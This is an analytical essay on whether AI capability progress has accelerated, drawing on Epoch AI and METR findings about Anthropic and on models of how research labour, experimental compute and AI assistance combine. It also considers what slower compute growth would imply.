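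Training compute for leading models had been growing about fivefold a year since 2020, so that steady growth does not explain why the pace of progress more than doubled. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores 136.8, higher than GPT-4's 126.2, although GPT-4 used roughly 60 times as much training compute.

But reasoning models also use more computation after initial training, because they generate long chains of text both during reinforcement learning and when they answer. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, a report from Epoch AI (2026), notes that several changes came within a few months of each other, including more computation per answer and heavier use of reinforcement learning. The faster progress is therefore evidence that initial training compute isn't the only thing that matters, but it isn't evidence against the importance of compute in general.

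For that report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted later results. On three measures, a pair of straight lines fitted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. These measures mostly test mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. The fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, the speed-up may be much smaller for work that is hard to check.

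### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR reported a further speed-up at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

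The main evidence for a speed-up comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR put the speed-up on well-specified tasks at about twofold and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

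Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

Epoch AI's public scores suggest that Anthropic was also partly catching up. Its best model scored 126.5 in February 2024, 146.9 in September 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026. Its score therefore rose about 13 points a year in the first period and 22 in the second, or 1.7 times as fast. The record among all developers was also 126.5 in February 2024 but had reached 150.3 by October 2025, leaving Anthropic more than three points behind. From then until June 2026 the record rose 18 points a year, up from 15 before, or only 1.2 times as fast.

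These comparisons use just three scores each, and ending on a record-breaking model flatters the later period. If the second period is extended to early August 2026, when Claude Fable 5 still held the record, the speed-up for all developers disappears. METR also had scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.)

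Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not account for the speed-up in AI progress. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

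Outsiders can't check much of this. METR writes that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", with the stated aim of withholding information that could help other developers. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would most want when judging whether compute is about to become a problem. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80 percent figure is still a guess, though METR's access makes it more reliable than an outsider's.

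METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause of *faster* progress. But training compute was still growing, and METR did not show what would have happened if that growth had stopped.

### Who gets the credit for extra experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

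$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}.$$

If both inputs double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55 percent of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Applied to METR's 80 percent, that would leave AI assistance with

$$0.80 \times 0.55 = 44\%$$

of the acceleration. This is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half.

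The argument depends on whether Anthropic really increased its experimental compute in step with AI assistance, and a strong incentive to do so is not proof that it did. There is some reason to doubt it. In a note from July, METR (2026) considered what an eightfold rise in code written at Anthropic would mean for research. If programming had taken half of researchers' time and the new code was as good as the old, one standard formula gives

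$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

times the output per researcher. Greenblatt's formula turns this into $2.8^{0.55} \approx 1.8$ times the progress with no additional compute, close to the 1.9 that METR later measured. If compute had risen 2.8-fold as well, progress should have been 2.8 times as fast.

However, more code may not mean proportionally more useful research. If researchers' real gain was only 1.9-fold, a 1.9-fold rise in compute would fit METR's result. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how fast its experimental compute has grown.

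If AI assistance led Anthropic to buy more chips, then in one sense AI caused the whole increase. But Tadepalli's accounting is more useful for predicting the effect of a chip shortage, because a company that can't get the chips won't get the part of the gain that depends on them.

### Can researchers replace chips?

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of compute halves relative to researchers' pay, a company that wants the most research for its money will use $2^{\sigma}$ times as much compute per researcher. At $\sigma = 2$ it uses four times as much, because chips can do much of what researchers did. At $\sigma = 0.5$ it uses only about 1.4 times as much, because extra chips are of little use without people to plan the experiments.

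A common formula for research output $R$ with labour $L$ and experimental compute $E$, here with equal weights, is

$$R = \left(\frac{L^{\rho}+E^{\rho}}{2}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

The formula needs a special case at $\sigma = 1$, where output is $\sqrt{LE}$, as in the farm example. At $\sigma = 0$, output is the smaller of the two inputs, as in the bicycle workshop.

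Now suppose AI multiplies research labour while experimental compute stays the same. If both inputs start at 1, output rises to the following levels:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of AI labour can more than double output, while with an elasticity of 1 or more there is no ceiling. The difference is modest when labour rises tenfold and enormous when it rises a thousandfold, so we can learn only a little from 2026 about what would happen with far more AI labour. For instance, METR's finding that progress roughly doubled is compatible with every row except the last.

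Attempts to measure the elasticity have not settled the question. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked at how AI companies responded as the relative prices of labour and compute changed, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The companies were growing very fast and may have bought chips for reasons other than price, which is a problem for this method. The best alternative would be for a company to give its teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues also suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

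A smaller experiment suggests that AI labour has limits of its own. Researchers had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared them with the people who compete to do this. Human labour cost roughly \$2,500 for each 1 percent speed-up. The agents found some improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. They seem to have used up the easy improvements quickly. More AI labour of the same quality would therefore have added little in this case, even with plenty of compute.

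### Methods that need bigger runs

Even if AI could do all the research without extra experiments, the resulting methods might still need larger training runs to be worth anything. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two simple models of capability $K$. In the usual one, capability depends on effective compute, so with methods $A$ and training compute $C$,

$$K = A \times C.$$

Better methods and more compute then help equally. The alternative is

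$$K = \min(A, C) \times C.$$

In this model, a better method helps only if the training run is large enough to use it. Suppose $A$ and $C$ are both 100, so that capability is 10,000 in either model. If researchers improve methods tenfold while compute stays the same, capability rises to 100,000 in the usual model but doesn't change in this one. If compute also rises tenfold, capability in this model reaches $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$, or a million. While compute stays fixed, capability can't exceed $C^2$, however good the methods become.

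Cunningham and colleagues present this as an extreme case, based on work by Gundlach and colleagues that they say shows "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong. Their conclusion seems fair for the change from LSTMs to Transformers, but not for later improvements to the Transformer, whose benefit hardly changed with scale.

They also suggest a way around the limit. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If the supply of compute had been fixed, they would have had little reason to look for such methods and no way to test them, and might instead have learned to get more out of small runs. University laboratories already do this to some extent. A company that could no longer get more chips could therefore stall at first and recover later as its researchers looked for different methods, though no one knows how long this would take.

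The same paper estimates whether AI progress could already keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in compute or human staff. A gain in ability has to make research more productive, better research has to improve the methods, and better methods have to bring a further gain in ability at least as large as the first. By rough estimates, a 1 percent increase in research effort eventually improves methods by 1 percent, and methods 1 percent better raise a model's score by about 0.065 points on Epoch AI's index. Progress would then be self-sustaining if each additional point made research more productive by at least

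$$\frac{1}{6.5} \approx 15\%.$$

For comparison, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI, and Claude models had gained 16 points since the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. That is a gain of about 9 percent per point ($4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably lower still. They also think it has been rising.

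The threshold may be too low. If 6.5 were right for training compute, as the calculation assumes, fivefold growth would add $6.5 \times \ln 5 \approx 10$ points a year without any better methods, but non-reasoning models gained only 6. Even if compute explained all 6 points, the figure would be 3.7, and the threshold would rise to 27 percent. This check assumes that the leading non-reasoning models followed the usual trend in compute, which they may not have. Still, both calculations suggest that AI progress in 2026 could not yet have sustained its own acceleration without more compute or people.

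That is compatible with METR's result, because AI assistance can double the speed of research while progress still depends on growing inputs. The speed-up may also be temporary if AI is good at only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one. Progress will be rapid while that process gets cheaper, but the total cost can fall by at most half.

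### What happens if compute grows more slowly

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. Training compute grows faster, at fivefold a year. Longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 and the chips for about 3.6, only a little more than the growth in the world's supply.

Once runs stop getting longer, a company can keep up fivefold growth only by taking a rapidly increasing share of the world's chips. If its largest run used a tenth of them, it would need all of them after

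$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln(5/3.3)} \approx 5.5\ \text{years}.$$

Long before then, it would be competing with other developers, its own customers and its own experiments. AI researchers need chips too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal programming had grown 100-fold in six months.

If training and experimental compute both grew only as fast as the chip supply, the slowdown would be mild. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon would double every nine and a half months instead of every seven, because growth of 3.3-fold a year is about 74 percent of fivefold growth on a logarithmic scale. Shortages of electricity or money, or local opposition, could slow progress more sharply. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months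 of 2026.

The next table compares what each view implies. Halving the growth rate means that growth falls from fivefold to about 2.2-fold a year. The doubling times start from the historical seven months, and the row for AI labour uses the 8.4-fold growth calculated earlier.

| View | If compute growth halves | If compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Only experiments improve methods | Time horizon doubles every 14 months | Progress fades towards zero |
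| Human researchers matter too | Every 12 to 13 months | Every 4 to 5 years |
| AI multiplies research labour 8.4-fold a year | Every 7 months | Every 12 to 13 months |
| Better methods work only in bigger runs | Capability grows half as fast | Capability stops rising, unless researchers find methods for small runs |
| AI progress sustains itself | Progress still accelerates | Progress still accelerates |

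The second and third rows assume an elasticity of substitution of 1. If it is lower, the third row is too optimistic, because additional AI labour would soon have too few experiments to work with. The last row also requires AI assistance to become considerably more valuable than the 9 percent per point estimated for 2026.

As long as compute, staff and AI assistance all grow together, most of these views fit the record about equally well. A much better test would be a company that ran short of chips while its AI researchers kept improving. If its progress slowed roughly in line with its compute, that would support Whitfill and colleagues. If progress hardly slowed, labour would have to be a better substitute for compute than they assumed.
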